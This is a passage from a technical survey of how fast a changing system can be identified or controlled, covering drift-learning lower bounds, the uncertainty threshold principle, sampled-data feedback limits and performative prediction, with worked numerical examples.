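If a system can move by 0.125 per step, an error of 0.25 can therefore go undetected. If it can move by 1 per step, an error of 1 can go undetected, and the system can move by another 1 before the next reading. The total of 2 equals the initial uncertainty, so the record does not help the observer predict the next step. Lin shows that, in general, there is a rate of change beyond which identification has no predictive value.

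Kailath's finding that noiseless identification is perfect up to BL = 1 seems to contradict this result because the two assume different things about how the system changes. Kailath assumes that the coefficients change smoothly enough for a few samples to determine their entire path. Lin limits only how far the system can move in one step, so it can make a detour between informative readings.

Noise separately limits the speed of identification when the signal-to-noise ratio is fixed. Lin proves that for an unchanging system running in continuous time, an observer can reach any accuracy in an arbitrarily short time by sampling faster and raising that ratio.

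Raginsky's bounds on identification error hold for any controller and any estimator. They treat identification as guessing which of N possible systems, each at least ε away from the others, produced the record. An estimator that is always accurate to within ε/2 can guess correctly. By Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, the record must then contain roughly log N units of information, and noise limits how much each reading supplies. If there are 100 candidates whose predicted outputs never differ by more than a tenth of the noise in a reading, each reading supplies at most 0.005 units. With fewer than about 320 readings, no estimator can be right at least half the time for every candidate.

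Raginsky also derives a minimum time for control. The system is

y(t+1) = A·y(t) + u(t) + noise

where y has n components, the noise in each has variance σ², and A is an unknown matrix of size n × n. The controller tries to keep y close to zero, and its regret is the average squared deviation beyond what the noise makes unavoidable. Any controller that keeps its data persistently exciting needs a time of at least order

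(n²σ²/ε)·log(1/ε)

before it can guarantee an average regret below ε. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies this minimum by 20. Doubling n quadruples it, because A has n² entries to learn.

The proof assumes that A never changes. It suggests, though, that if A kept changing to an unrelated matrix before the minimum time had passed, the controller would start over each time and never reach ε.

### The cost of learning under drift

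Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, prove a limit for systems that do change. In each of T rounds a learner chooses an action x, a list of d numbers, and receives the reward xᵀθ(t) plus noise. The parameters θ(t) can move in any way, as long as the lengths of all their moves add up to at most B_T (which has nothing to do with the bandwidth B). The regret is the total reward that the learner misses compared with someone who always knows θ(t). For every learner, some permitted movement makes the regret at least of order

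d^(2/3) · B_T^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

The proof divides the T rounds into blocks of H rounds. Within a block θ is constant, and each of its entries is either +√(d/4H) or −√(d/4H). Knowing the signs in one block doesn't help the learner predict those in the next, so it has to start over in every block. The entries are just small enough that the learner can't reliably infer their signs from H noisy rewards, and it loses at least order d√H in each block. The total loss over the T/H blocks is therefore at least order dT/√H.

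Shorter blocks raise this loss but use up the movement budget faster. θ moves at most d/√H from one block to the next, so its total movement is at most dT/H^(3/2). The shortest blocks that stay within B_T have length H = (dT/B_T)^(2/3). Substituting this H into dT/√H gives the bound.

For example, when d = 1, σ = 1 and the parameter θ moves by 0.001 per round on average, the blocks are 100 rounds long and θ is either 0.05 or −0.05. The best action is +1 or −1, whichever matches the sign of θ, and the wrong one loses 0.1 per round. Even the average of 100 rewards has a standard error of 0.1, twice the size of θ, so with normally distributed noise the best possible guess of the sign is wrong at least 31% of the time. The learner therefore loses at least 0.031 per round on average, compared with 0.05 for blind guessing. This happens even if the signs are chosen by coin flips.

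Dividing the bound by T gives the average loss per round, which is of order d^(2/3)·(B_T/T)^(1/3). Cheung and colleagues assume that B_T grows more slowly than T, so the average bound shrinks towards zero. If B_T equals √T, for example, the factor (B_T/T)^(1/3) falls from 0.22 after 10,000 rounds to 0.1 after a million. But if the parameters keep moving at a steady average rate v, then B_T = vT and the factor stays at v^(1/3). The construction still works in that case, provided that v is small enough for a block to last many rounds, so the average loss never falls to zero, however many rounds there are.

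The block construction follows earlier work by Besbes, Gur and Zeevi on choosing among K separate options. According to Cheung and colleagues, the best achievable regret for that problem is of order (K·B_T)^(1/3)·T^(2/3). Keskin and Zeevi proved a lower bound with the same powers of B_T and T for their seller.

The typical error in tracking a ramp also grows as the cube root of the ramp's rate of change, so the squared error grows as the rate to the power 2/3. Srikanth and Aggarwal (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Predictive Flow Matching Under Distribution Drift*, study neural networks that learn to generate data resembling their training examples and are used each round before that round's data arrive. The minimum regret over T rounds is of order T^(1/3)·V^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, where V is the total movement of the data's distribution. At a steady rate v, the regret per round is therefore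 about v^(2/3). With v = 0.001, that is 0.01, compared with 0.1 for Cheung and colleagues' learner, ignoring constants.

Srikanth and Aggarwal also prove that if the distribution changes N times, their method's regret grows only in proportion to N + 1, again up to logarithmic factors and the errors of fitting the network. A few large changes can therefore cause less regret than constant small ones, as in Keskin and Zeevi's market.

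Lower bounds of this kind are worst-case results. Some permitted movement causes the stated loss, but an actual system may be much easier to follow. For a random walk, the error grows only with the square root of the typical step.

### Two ways to fail

"Too fast to identify" can mean that the readings do not determine the parameters, or that they determine them too roughly to be useful. Different theorems prove the two claims:

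| Result | Does it need noise? | What no estimator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Kailath, Bello and later proofs | No | Identify every system in the class stably once BL, or the area, exceeds 1 |
| Lin | No | Push the worst-case error below a floor that rises with the speed of change |
| Error floor σ√q | Yes | Track a random walk more accurately than this |
| Raginsky | Yes | Identify a fixed system quickly and accurately |
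| Cheung and colleagues | Yes | Bring the average loss to zero if total movement keeps pace with time |

Only Kailath's and Bello's conditions have a sharp threshold, and that threshold does not depend on how much error the user can tolerate. Lin's result lies in between. Its error floor rises smoothly as the system changes faster, until the record no longer improves on prior knowledge and estimation fails completely.

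When noise sets the limit, the maximum speed depends on how much error the user can tolerate. If the tolerable error doubles, a random walk may take steps four times as large, and a ramp may be eight times as steep. Less noisy sensors also raise the maximum speed, but they do not move the threshold BL = 1, which applies even with perfect readings. A second sensor that responds to the parameters in a different, known way helps there, as does knowledge of how the parameters move together.

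Showing that a system has passed Kailath's threshold requires counting the parameters that change independently and the informative readings that arrive in the meantime. Showing that the error is too large requires knowing the noise, the speed of change and the accuracy that the decision needs. In either case, a controller may still be able to keep the system stable, because it may not need to know all the parameters.

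## When no controller can keep up

Unlike an estimator, a controller must hold the system's state near a target while it learns. The state keeps moving meanwhile, and in an unstable system it grows. If the corrections are too weak or too late, the system loses mean-square stability, meaning the average squared size of the state no longer stays bounded.

### The uncertainty threshold

Let x be the deviation from the target and u the controller's input, and let

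x(t+1) = a(t)·x(t) + b(t)·u(t) + noise

The parameter a sets how much of the deviation carries over to the next step, and b sets how strongly the input acts. Suppose both take new random values at every step, independent of each other and of the past, with means ā and b̄ and variances σ_a² and σ_b². The controller has these four numbers and measures x exactly, but it must choose u before the new a and b take effect.

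If the controller sets u = −g·x, then each step multiplies the mean square of x by

σ_a² + g²σ_b² + (ā − g·b̄)²

and adds the variance of the noise. A stronger response g reduces the average carry-over, ā − g·b̄, but also lets in more of the randomness of b. The best choice is g = āb̄/(σ_b² + b̄²), which leaves a growth factor of

m = σ_a² + ā²σ_b²/(σ_b² + b̄²)

If m is below 1, the mean square of x settles at the noise variance divided by 1 − m. If m is 1 or more, it grows without limit. No other controller does better, because the record contains no information about the next a and b, and no other input gives the next x a smaller mean square for a given current x. *The uncertainty threshold principle* (Athans, Ku and Gershwin, 1977) named this limit.

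For example, suppose a deviation grows by 10% a step on average if nobody acts (ā = 1.1), with σ_a = 0.2 and b̄ = 1. The result then depends on how uncertain the effect of the input is:

| Standard deviation of b | Best response g | Growth factor m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 1.01 |

As b becomes less certain, the best controller acts less, because every action adds randomness. In the last row, the controller does too little to stop the growth, but doing more would speed it up.

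Economists were early users of such models. *The Effects of Discounted Cost on the Uncertainty Threshold Principle* (Ku, Athans and Varaiya, 1977) cites Gregory Chow, who proposed random parameters to represent unpredictable future changes in an economy's key multipliers. The paper also shows that when planners discount future costs, an optimal long-run rule can exist even though deviations keep growing. If a cost one step ahead counts α times as much as a cost now, such a rule exists as long as m is below 1/α. With α = 0.95, that limit is 1.053, so the last row of the table has an optimal rule, but the mean-square deviation under it still grows by at least 0.8% a step. The discounted total stays finite only because the planner gives little weight to distant steps, where the deviations are huge. The paper therefore advises checking stability separately.

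If the controller has the exact value of b, the growth factor is σ_a², and the average growth ā drops out. A deviation that would grow a hundredfold at every step is harmless if the growth is exactly predictable, because the controller can cancel it each time. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) prove in *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* that the controller doesn't need an exact measurement of x. As long as σ_a² is below 1 and extreme values are not too common, a fixed number of bits per step is enough, so measuring x more precisely does not move the threshold. When the state jumps outside the expected range, their controller stops acting and widens the range at each step until it finds the state again.

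Measuring more often helps. Suppose ā = 2, σ_a = 0.3 and b = 1. If the controller measures x at every step, the growth factor is 0.09. If it measures only every second step, the deviation left after the first step grows for another step, and the factor between measurements is 0.37. With a measurement every third step, the factor is 1.5, and no controller can stabilize the system.

### Two hidden regimes

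Parameters rarely take unrelated values at every step. Guo, in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, surveys results on systems whose parameters stay the same for a while and then switch. In the simplest case b is 1, a equals either A₁ or A₂, and it switches from one to the other with probability p at each step. The controller has A₁, A₂ and p, but can't observe which regime is in force. It can stabilise the system in mean square if and only if

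(A₂ − A₁)²·p(1−p) < 1

Xue, Guo and Huang (2001), in *Towards understanding the capability of adaptation for time-varying systems*, studied this case first.

The left-hand side is the variance of a that remains unpredictable one step ahead. When the state is large, the noise hardly matters, and the controller can tell from the latest change in the state which regime was just in force. The next a keeps the same value with probability 1−p and switches to the other with probability p. The two values are G apart, so the variance is G²p(1−p). The controller cancels the average, and this variance remains as the growth factor, just as σ_a² does when a is redrawn at every step.

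| Switching probability p | Average stay in a regime | Largest gap between A₁ and A₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 steps | 3.3 |

Speed alone doesn't set the limit. A system that switches nine times in ten is as easy to stabilise as one that switches once in ten, because the two are equally predictable. The hardest case is p = 0.5, where the current regime gives no information about the next one. If the controller could observe the regime before acting, it could cancel a exactly, and no gap would be too large.

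Guo's similar condition for any number of regimes and state variables is that a set of linked matrix equations has a solution. The theorem requires that some feedback rule makes the regimes distinguishable.

The same reasoning suggests that if a follows a random walk with drift variance q and b is 1, the system is stabilisable when q is below 1. The controller uses the last value of a, and the unpredictable part of the next value has variance q. This condition does not depend on the measurement noise σ², although the error floor σ√q for an estimator with a constant regressor does. Here the regressor is the state itself, so the data become more informative as the state grows, as in a burst.

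### Weaker and stronger kinds of stability

Mean-square stability is only one possible requirement. Ranade and Sahai (2017), in *Control Capacity*, study a system whose growth factor a is fixed, but where the effect b of the input is random and independent at each step. They define control capacity as the greatest rate, in bits per step, at which feedback can shrink the state. Stabilizing the system requires a capacity greater than log₂ a. One bit per step halves the state, so a system that doubles at each step needs more than one bit.

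For mean-square stability the capacity is

C = ½·log₂(1 + b̄²/σ_b²)

which restates the uncertainty threshold for σ_a = 0. It has the same form as the formula for how much information a noisy radio channel can carry. Here b̄²/σ_b² takes the place of the ratio of signal to noise.

Ranade and Sahai also calculated the capacity for stricter and looser requirements. In one example the mean of b was about four times its standard deviation. Converted from bits into growth per step, their results give the following limits:

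| Requirement | Largest a, uniform b | Largest a, normal b |
|---|---|---|
| State certain to stay within a fixed limit | 2.3 | 1 |
| Mean square of the state bounded | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| State very unlikely to exceed some fixed limit | 6.8 | 7.8 |

When b is normally distributed, no controller can guarantee a limit on a growing state, because b can take any value. The loosest requirement can still be met with almost twice as much growth as the mean-square one. At a = 6, very rare, very large excursions make the mean square grow without bound, but most runs stay close to the target most of the time.

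Suppose the state grows tenfold at each step, and the controller's input either cancels it completely or does nothing, with equal probability. The state returns to about zero every two steps on average. But k failures in a row, which have probability 1/2ᵏ, multiply the square of the state by 100ᵏ, so the mean square grows without bound. Mean-square stability would require a growth factor below 1.41.

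Beyond the loosest limit, the probability that the state exceeds any given bound, however large, tends to 1 under every controller. Ranade and Sahai also show that adding measurement noise and outside disturbances does not change these limits, as long as the noise and disturbances have finite moments.

### Fixed systems that outrun learning

A system can defeat every controller even if it never changes. Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, consider

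y(t+1) = f(y(t)) + u(t) + noise

where f is a fixed but completely unknown function and the noise is bounded. All the controller has to go on is a limit L on how steep f can be over long distances: two points a distance d apart can have values of f that differ by about Ld at most. Xie and Guo prove that a controller can stabilise every such system if L is below 3/2 + √2, about 2.91. If L is at or above this number, some function f defeats any given controller.

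A controller can fail to keep up because it learns f only at the states it has visited. Suppose those states span a range of width R, and the latest state extended the range by δ. The controller has no data on f there, so it uses the value at the nearest point visited earlier, which may be wrong by Lδ. Its safest move is to aim for the middle of the range. If it misses by Lδ, and Lδ is more than R/2, the state lands outside the range again, by Lδ − R/2. The table follows the worst case without noise, starting from δ = 1 and R = 2.

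| Step | Width of the range, L = 2 | Width of the range, L = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 45 |

With L = 2 the misses shrink relative to the range, and soon every state lands on familiar ground. With L = 4 each miss takes the state further into unknown territory than the last. The width follows

R(t+1) = (L + ½)·R(t) − L·R(t−1)

For L > 1, the solutions can keep growing forever only if (L + ½)² ≥ 4L, which means L ≥ 3/2 + √2.

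Prior knowledge raises this limit. If f is known to be symmetric, so that its value at y also gives its value at −y, each visit gives information about f at two points. The same calculation with a range centred on zero then gives a limit of 4.

The limit is also 4 in another problem that Guo describes. The system is y(t+1) = θ·f(y(t)) + u(t) + noise, where the function f is known and grows like yᵇ for large y, but the constant θ is unknown. If the exponent b is below 4, ordinary least squares combined with feedback stabilises the system and eventually controls it as well as possible. If b is 4 or more, there is a positive probability under any controller that the state grows faster than exponentially.

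A rough calculation explains the number. A reading taken at state y(t−1) determines θ to within about 1/y(t−1)ᵇ, if the noise has size 1. The next state multiplies this error by y(t)ᵇ, so

y(t+1) ≈ (y(t)/y(t−1))ᵇ

Suppose the state has just gone from 10 to 100. With b = 3, it next reaches 1,000, stays there for another step and then falls to about 1. With b = 5, it reaches 100,000 and then 10¹⁵. The estimate of θ still improves at every step when b = 5, but the growing state amplifies the remaining error faster. Without noise, a single reading would give θ exactly, and any b would be manageable. More unknown parameters make the problem harder, and if f grows faster than a straight line, enough of them make stabilisation impossible in general.

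### How often to measure

In continuous time, the limit depends on how often the controller measures the state. Suppose the state follows dx/dt = f(x) + u, where f is unknown but |f(x)| is at most L|x| + c. The controller reads the state every h time units and holds its input constant in between. Guo reports that feedback can stabilise every system of this kind if Lh is below ln 4 (about 1.39), and that no feedback can do so if Lh is above 7.53. *An impossibility theorem on sampled-data feedback of uncertain nonlinear systems* (Ren and Guo, 2005) lowered the upper threshold to about 4.76.

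The product Lh is the interval between readings, h, multiplied by the fastest growth rate allowed, L. A deviation that grows at rate L doubles every 0.69/L units of time. Readings every two doubling times are just about enough, and readings more than about seven doubling times apart are too rare for any controller. If deviations could double in a week, a controller could hold the system by measuring and acting every ten days, but not every two months. Ren, Cheng and Guo (2014), in *Further Results on Limitations of Sampled-Data Feedback*, still list log 4 as the value of Lh below which success is guaranteed, so the range from two to seven doubling times remains undecided.

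These bounds assume that f grows no faster than a straight line. According to earlier work that Ren and colleagues cite, some systems with faster growth and continuous random disturbances have no sampled feedback that works from every starting point, even if f is known and the controller samples very fast.

Like the lower bounds for estimators, these theorems are worst-case results. They also concern stability from every starting point, so a controller may still work near the target and fail only after a large disturbance.

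### Stability with a permanent loss

Between perfect control and losing the system, there is a wide range of cases in which the controller keeps the state bounded but performs worse because it doesn't know the system's current dynamics. *Online Control of Unknown Time-Varying Dynamical Systems* (Minasyan, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) measures this shortfall as regret, the extra control cost compared with the best fixed policy from a certain class, chosen in hindsight. The paper defines a system's variability σ² as the average squared distance between its response to inputs at each moment and its average response over the run. It proves that for any learner, there are systems on which regret over T steps is at least of order Tσ.

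The example system is stable. Its state is b(t)·u(t) plus a disturbance, and b takes a new random value at each step. The benchmark policy responds to the true disturbances, which a learner that doesn't know b can't separate from the effects of its own input. If the learner knew the system's parameters in advance, its regret per step could shrink to zero even though the parameters change.

Minasyan and colleagues also give an algorithm whose regret is of order Tσ + T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, so the part due to variability cannot shrink much further. The algorithm usually acts on its current estimates, but in a randomly chosen fraction T^(−1/3) of short periods it applies random inputs to learn the system. Over a million steps, this probing takes about 1% of the time. The system must be stable without control or have a known stabilising controller. Minasyan and colleagues also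 prove that finding a nearly optimal fixed feedback rule for a changing system is computationally intractable (NP-hard), even when every future change is known.

Later work changed the measure of variability or weakened the assumptions. *Change Point Detection Approach for Online Control of Unknown Time Varying Dynamical Systems* (2022) aims for regret per step that shrinks to zero when the number of changes grows more slowly than the number of steps. The method in *Online Stabilization of Unknown Linear Time-Varying Systems* (2023) keeps a system stable if its parameters change rarely or drift slowly, but it must solve an optimisation problem at every step, and that problem gets larger as data accumulate.

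Bartos, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Certainty-Equivalent Adaptive LQR for Linear Systems with Unknown Time-Varying Parameters*, replace this with two standard parts. An LMS filter updates the estimate after each reading, and the controller then applies the rule that would be optimal if the estimate were exact and the parameters never changed again. They prove that the state stays bounded if the set of possible parameter values and the filter's gain are both small enough. The sum of the squared states is at most a constant times the total squared noise, plus a constant times the total distance the parameters move, plus a term for the starting error. Under steady drift, the average squared state therefore stays bounded, and the bound is lower for slower drift.

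The proof needs no persistent excitation, because a parameter error in an unexcited direction does no harm until the system moves in that direction. The prediction error then rises, and the filter starts to correct the parameter error. The condition on the set of possible values keeps the system from diverging in the meantime.

### Predictable change and measured causes

Making the change more predictable can get around any threshold based on unpredictable variance. If a parameter moves along a ramp, a trend-following filter removes most of the lag, and only departures from the trend count towards the growth factor. Seasonal change and regular alternation work the same way.

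This assumes that the pattern continues. Suppose the gap between two regimes is 3 and the controller is designed for a system that switches nine times in ten. If the system does switch that often, the growth factor is 0.81. If it switches only once in ten steps, the controller usually compensates for the wrong regime, and the growth factor is 6.6. A controller that treated both regimes as equally likely would have a growth factor of 2.25 in either case. The system would still be unstable, but far less so than with a factor of 6.6.

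Measuring the cause of a change can help a controller keep up even if the change has no pattern. Suppose a is redrawn at every step with a standard deviation of 1.5, and b is known. The growth factor is 2.25, so no controller can hold the system. If a measurable variable explains 60% of the variance of a, and the controller reads it before acting, the growth factor falls to 0.9. For example, a robot that weighs each load before lifting it doesn't need to infer the weight from how its arm moves.

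Ranade and Sahai calculate the value of such information when b is uniformly distributed over an interval. One bit reveals which half of the interval b is in, and two bits reveal which quarter. Once the controller has several bits, each further bit adds about one bit of control capacity, which doubles the growth per step it can handle. The first bit can add more or less capacity than that. If the mean of b is only a tenth of its standard deviation, the first bit often reveals whether the input will push the state up or down, and under the loosest kind of stability it adds slightly more than one bit of capacity.

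The information has to arrive before the action, and the relation between the measured variable and the parameter has to be known. If this relation also changes, the controller has to learn it, and the same limits on learning speed apply.

### Fast variation that averages out

Very fast change can be easier to handle than moderately fast change. Suppose a controller measures and corrects the state once a day. Between corrections, the state grows or shrinks at a rate that fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of 2 per day. If the rate takes one value for the whole day, the day's growth has a variance of 4, well above the threshold. If it takes n independent values during the day, each acts for only 1/n of the time, and the variance becomes

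(1 + 4/n²)ⁿ − 1

| Changes of rate per day | Unpredictable variance of the day's growth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.04 |

At six or more changes a day, the variance is below 1 and a daily correction keeps the system stable. Electronic power supplies rely on this kind of averaging to deliver a nearly steady voltage while switching a current on and off thousands of times a second. The controller only has to follow the average rate, which may change slowly.

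Averaging works only if the fluctuations do not grow as they get faster and their average is constant or drifts slowly. The state must also accumulate the fluctuations instead of reacting fully to each one. Averaging doesn't apply to the system with two hidden regimes, because every step multiplies the whole state by A₁ or A₂. It doesn't apply to a random walk either, because the steps add up, and running the walk faster moves the parameter further in a day.

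### Steering without identifying

A controller can also skip learning the parameters and use robust feedback, a single fixed rule that works for every value in a known range. If b is 1 and a always lies between two limits, the controller can cancel the midpoint. The remaining coefficient is at most half the width of the range, so the state shrinks at every step if the range is narrower than 2, however fast or unpredictably a moves within it. Feedback allows the same gap of 2 when regimes switch at random with p = 0.5. A controller that learns can handle a gap of up to 10 when p is 0.01, so learning helps a lot if the system changes rarely and hardly at all if it changes unpredictably at every step.

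When a is fixed and b varies between two positive limits b₁ and b₂, Ranade and Sahai's worst-case capacity gives the matching condition that the growth factor a must be below (b₂ + b₁)/(b₂ − b₁). For b between 0.5 and 1.5, for example, a must be below 2. If b can be zero or change sign, no controller can guarantee a fixed limit on the state of a growing system.

Integral feedback adds up past errors and keeps adjusting the input until the error disappears. For the hydraulic valve, with a target pressure r, the rule would be

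u(t+1) = u(t) + κ·(r − y(t))

where y is the measured pressure and κ sets the strength of the correction. Each reading removes a fraction kκ of the error, where k is the valve's slope. With κ = 1/600, that fraction is 12% when the engine is cold and k is 70, and 8% when it is warm and k is 50. As the valve warms up, the pressure stays within about 0.015 bar of the target, roughly the error of the best exponential filter in estimating that pressure. The controller never estimates k or b.

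The rule requires the right sign for k and a rough estimate of its size, because kκ has to lie between 0 and 2. The upper limit falls as the readings get older. If the correction acts on a reading that is 10 steps old, the rule is stable only when kκ is below 0.15, and with readings 100 steps old only when it is below 0.016. Errors then fade slowly, and disturbances that come and go faster than the errors fade pass through uncorrected.

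Guo (2019) notes in the lecture *Feedback and Uncertainty* that more than 95% of control loops in the process industries use PID control. PID control combines the present error, the sum of past errors and the error's current trend, and needs no model of the system. Engineers therefore control most industrial processes without identifying them, although many of these loops are thought to be badly tuned.

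Guo also warns that social and economic systems may fall outside the traditional framework of control theory. Their parts can have their own objectives and, unlike a valve, may change how they respond because someone has built a controller for them.

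## Systems that change because they are being modelled

Unlike a valve, people often respond to a model of their behaviour. The classic statement of this problem is the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that relations estimated from past data cannot predict the effects of a new policy, because people adjust their behaviour to the policy. Suppose past records show unemployment falling by half a point whenever inflation rises by a point. The relation may exist only because the higher inflation surprised firms and workers. If a central bank then raises inflation to reduce unemployment, people come to expect it and build it into wages and prices, and the fall in unemployment per point of inflation shrinks towards zero. The size of that fall depends on the policy, so even unlimited data from the old policy would not have given its value under the new one.

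### Retraining on data that the model has changed

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study the same problem for predictive models. One of their examples is a bank that charges a higher interest rate to borrowers it considers likely to default, which makes them more likely to default. They call such a prediction performative because it influences the outcome it predicts.

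Let D(θ) be the distribution of the data that appear once a model with parameters θ is in use. The sensitivity ε (unrelated to the tracking error ε(t)) limits how strongly the data react. For any two models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

where W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, if loan applicants shift a feature such as their number of credit lines by ε for each unit of weight the bank's model puts on it, the sensitivity is ε.

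The usual response to changing data is to retrain. Each round, the modeller picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here γ is the loss's strong convexity, its least curvature as the parameters vary, and β is its smoothness, the most its gradient can change per unit of change in the data or the parameters. When the model changes by some distance, the data move by at most ε times that distance, and the best model then moves by at most β/γ times as far as the data did. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the gap to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. Without these conditions, retraining can fail. If the loss is linear in θ, for example, even a tiny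 reaction of the data to the model can make the model alternate forever between the two ends of its range.

For a single parameter and squared error, γ and β are equal, so the threshold is 1. Suppose the default rate is 2% plus s times the bank's last estimate, and the bank has enough borrowers to measure the rate exactly.

| Round | Estimate, s = 0.5 | Estimate, s = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
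| 1 | 3% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 7.3% |
| 3 | 3.75% | 10.7% |

With a slope of s = 0.5, the stable estimate is 4%, and the gap between the bank's estimate and that value halves every round. With s = 1.2, the only balance point is −10%, which is impossible for a default rate, and the gap grows by a fifth every round. After 13 rounds, the bank correctly predicts that every borrower will default. Convergence is slow when s is just below 1: shrinking the gap a hundredfold takes 7 rounds at s = 0.5 and 44 at s = 0.9.

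The reaction can also push the other way. Suppose a navigation app forecasts the delay on a road, and drivers avoid the road when the forecast is high, so that the actual delay is 22 minutes minus 1.2 times the forecast. A forecast of 10 minutes would be correct. Starting from 11, retraining gives 8.8, then 11.4, then 8.3, in ever wider swings. The app can fix this by moving its forecast only halfway to each new reading, which cuts the forecast's distance from 10 tenfold every round. For the bank with a slope of 1.2, smaller updates only slow the runaway.

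The threshold therefore applies to retraining but not to every learner. The app could also model how drivers react to its forecasts. It can work out a slope of −1.2 from its first two forecasts, 11 and 8.8, and the delays that followed, and then calculate the right forecast at once. This works only while drivers keep reacting in the same way.

### Stable forecasts and good ones

The bank's stable estimate of 4% is accurate, but twice as many borrowers default as would if the interest rate did not react to the estimate. The estimate's stability shows only that the model fits the data it helps produce.

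A stable model may not be the best predictor. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. In one version, the forecast chance of heads is 50% + θ for half of the tosses and 50% − θ for the other half. The actual chance is 50% plus or minus (10 points + 0.3θ), with the same sign as the forecast. The stable value of θ is 14.3 points, where the forecasts match the frequencies. The lowest squared error comes at 25 points, where the forecast for the first half is 75% but the frequency is 67.5%. The more extreme forecasts are less accurate about the chances but make the outcomes more predictable, so the squared error is 0.225, against 0.230 at the stable value. Retraining would move θ away from 25 points, because a lower value fits the resulting data better.

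Perdomo and colleagues also prove that, for a strongly convex loss that changes at a limited rate as the data change, the distance between stable and best models is at most proportional to ε, so a stable model is close to the best one if the data react weakly.

Finding the best model requires knowing how the data react to the model, which can't be learned while the model stays the same. If the bank's estimate stays at 4%, its data fit both a base rate of 2% with a slope of 0.5 and a base rate of 4% with no reaction. Good control of a valve produces uninformative data in the same way. To find out which is right, the bank would have to vary its estimates deliberately and charge some borrowers the wrong rate.

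### Jumps, outside drift and delay

Many reactions are abrupt. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes public schools in Wisconsin that help students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The actual chance jumps at the cutoff, so no finite ε describes the reaction. In an extreme case, an event happens if and only if its forecast is at most 50%. No forecast is then stable, and retraining on the latest round makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1. Even when the reaction is smooth, finding a single stable model above the threshold is PPAD-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it is known.

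Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by choosing at random among several models. They prove that if a learner's average regret shrinks to zero, a random choice among all the models it has used becomes stable, however strongly the data react to the model. In the extreme case, a forecaster that averages all past outcomes instead of using the latest one settles near 50%. The result assumes a bounded set of models and, like all such results, doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since the bank that predicts universal default is also at a stable point.

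Each new model also takes time to deploy, and the modeller sees the reaction only afterwards. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), by the same two researchers, points out that a platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release only a few dozen models a year. Its method needs on the order of d·log(1/tolerance) releases, where d is the number of parameters. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, that is about 70 releases for ten parameters and a tolerance of 0.001, while a simple gradient method with a general convex loss would need about a million. Even 70 releases would take two years at 35 a year, and the guarantee assumes that people's reaction to any given model stays the same throughout.

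Data can drift for outside reasons while also reacting to the model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, treat the data as a mixture in which a share α changes for outside reasons and the rest responds to the model. Each round of retraining then multiplies the gap by at most (1−α)εβ/γ, so a larger α makes retraining more stable. If a quarter of the bank's borrowers are unaffected by its rates, a slope of 1.2 becomes 0.9, and retraining converges. They bound the total loss from tracking the moving stable model by a constant plus a multiple of the distance that model moves, and conclude that retraining works under mild drift but fails when shifts are unpredictable.

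Feedback also amplifies outside drift. Suppose the overall slope is 0.9 and outside causes add 0.01 points to the default rate each round. The rate will eventually climb by 0.1 points a round, because each increase raises the bank's next estimate, which raises the rate again. A forecast based on the last round will then be 0.1 points too low. To the bank, the market will seem to drift ten times as fast as it does, because nine tenths of the movement is the bank's own effect.

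In other systems the reaction is gradual. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a "stateful" version of the theory in which the next data depend on both the current data and the model in use. Suppose borrowers move a tenth of the way towards their full reaction each round and the bank retrains every round. At a slope of 0.5, the gap then takes 14 rounds to halve instead of one. At a slope of 1.2, it grows by only 2% a round, which is easy to mistake for slow drift with an outside cause.

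A pure delay is worse when the reaction opposes the forecast. If drivers respond to the app's forecast five or more rounds late, moving the forecast half of the way each time no longer works, because the swings slowly grow. Moving it a tenth of the way works with delays of up to about 35 rounds, but tracking is slower.

### Several learners at once

When several learners model the same people, each changes the data that the others see. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that earlier convergence results for such cases need a condition on the learners' joint sensitivity, because a condition on each learner's sensitivity separately is not enough.

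Suppose two banks lend to the same people. Each bank's default rate rises by 0.5 points for every point its own estimate rises, and by 0.6 points for every point the other bank's estimate rises, because higher payments to one lender leave less money for the other. If only one bank retrains its model, the gap between its estimate and the stable level halves every round. If both retrain and both start one point above the stable level, each bank's gap becomes 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 points after one round and keeps growing by 10% every round.

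Either bank could test its own effect by varying its rates while the other keeps its rates fixed. It would measure a slope of 0.5 and correctly conclude that its own feedback is safe, even though the two banks' combined feedback is unstable.

Even weak links between lenders can make the shared gap grow if there are enough lenders. If each lender's own slope is 0.5 and the slope between any two lenders is 0.01, the gap grows once there are more than 51 lenders.

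Faster learning makes this worse. If both banks move only a tenth of the way to each new reading, the shared gap grows by 1% a round instead of 10%. In earlier sections, more frequent updates helped an estimator keep up with drift that came from outside. Here the drift each bank tracks comes from the other's learning, so it speeds up as both banks learn faster.

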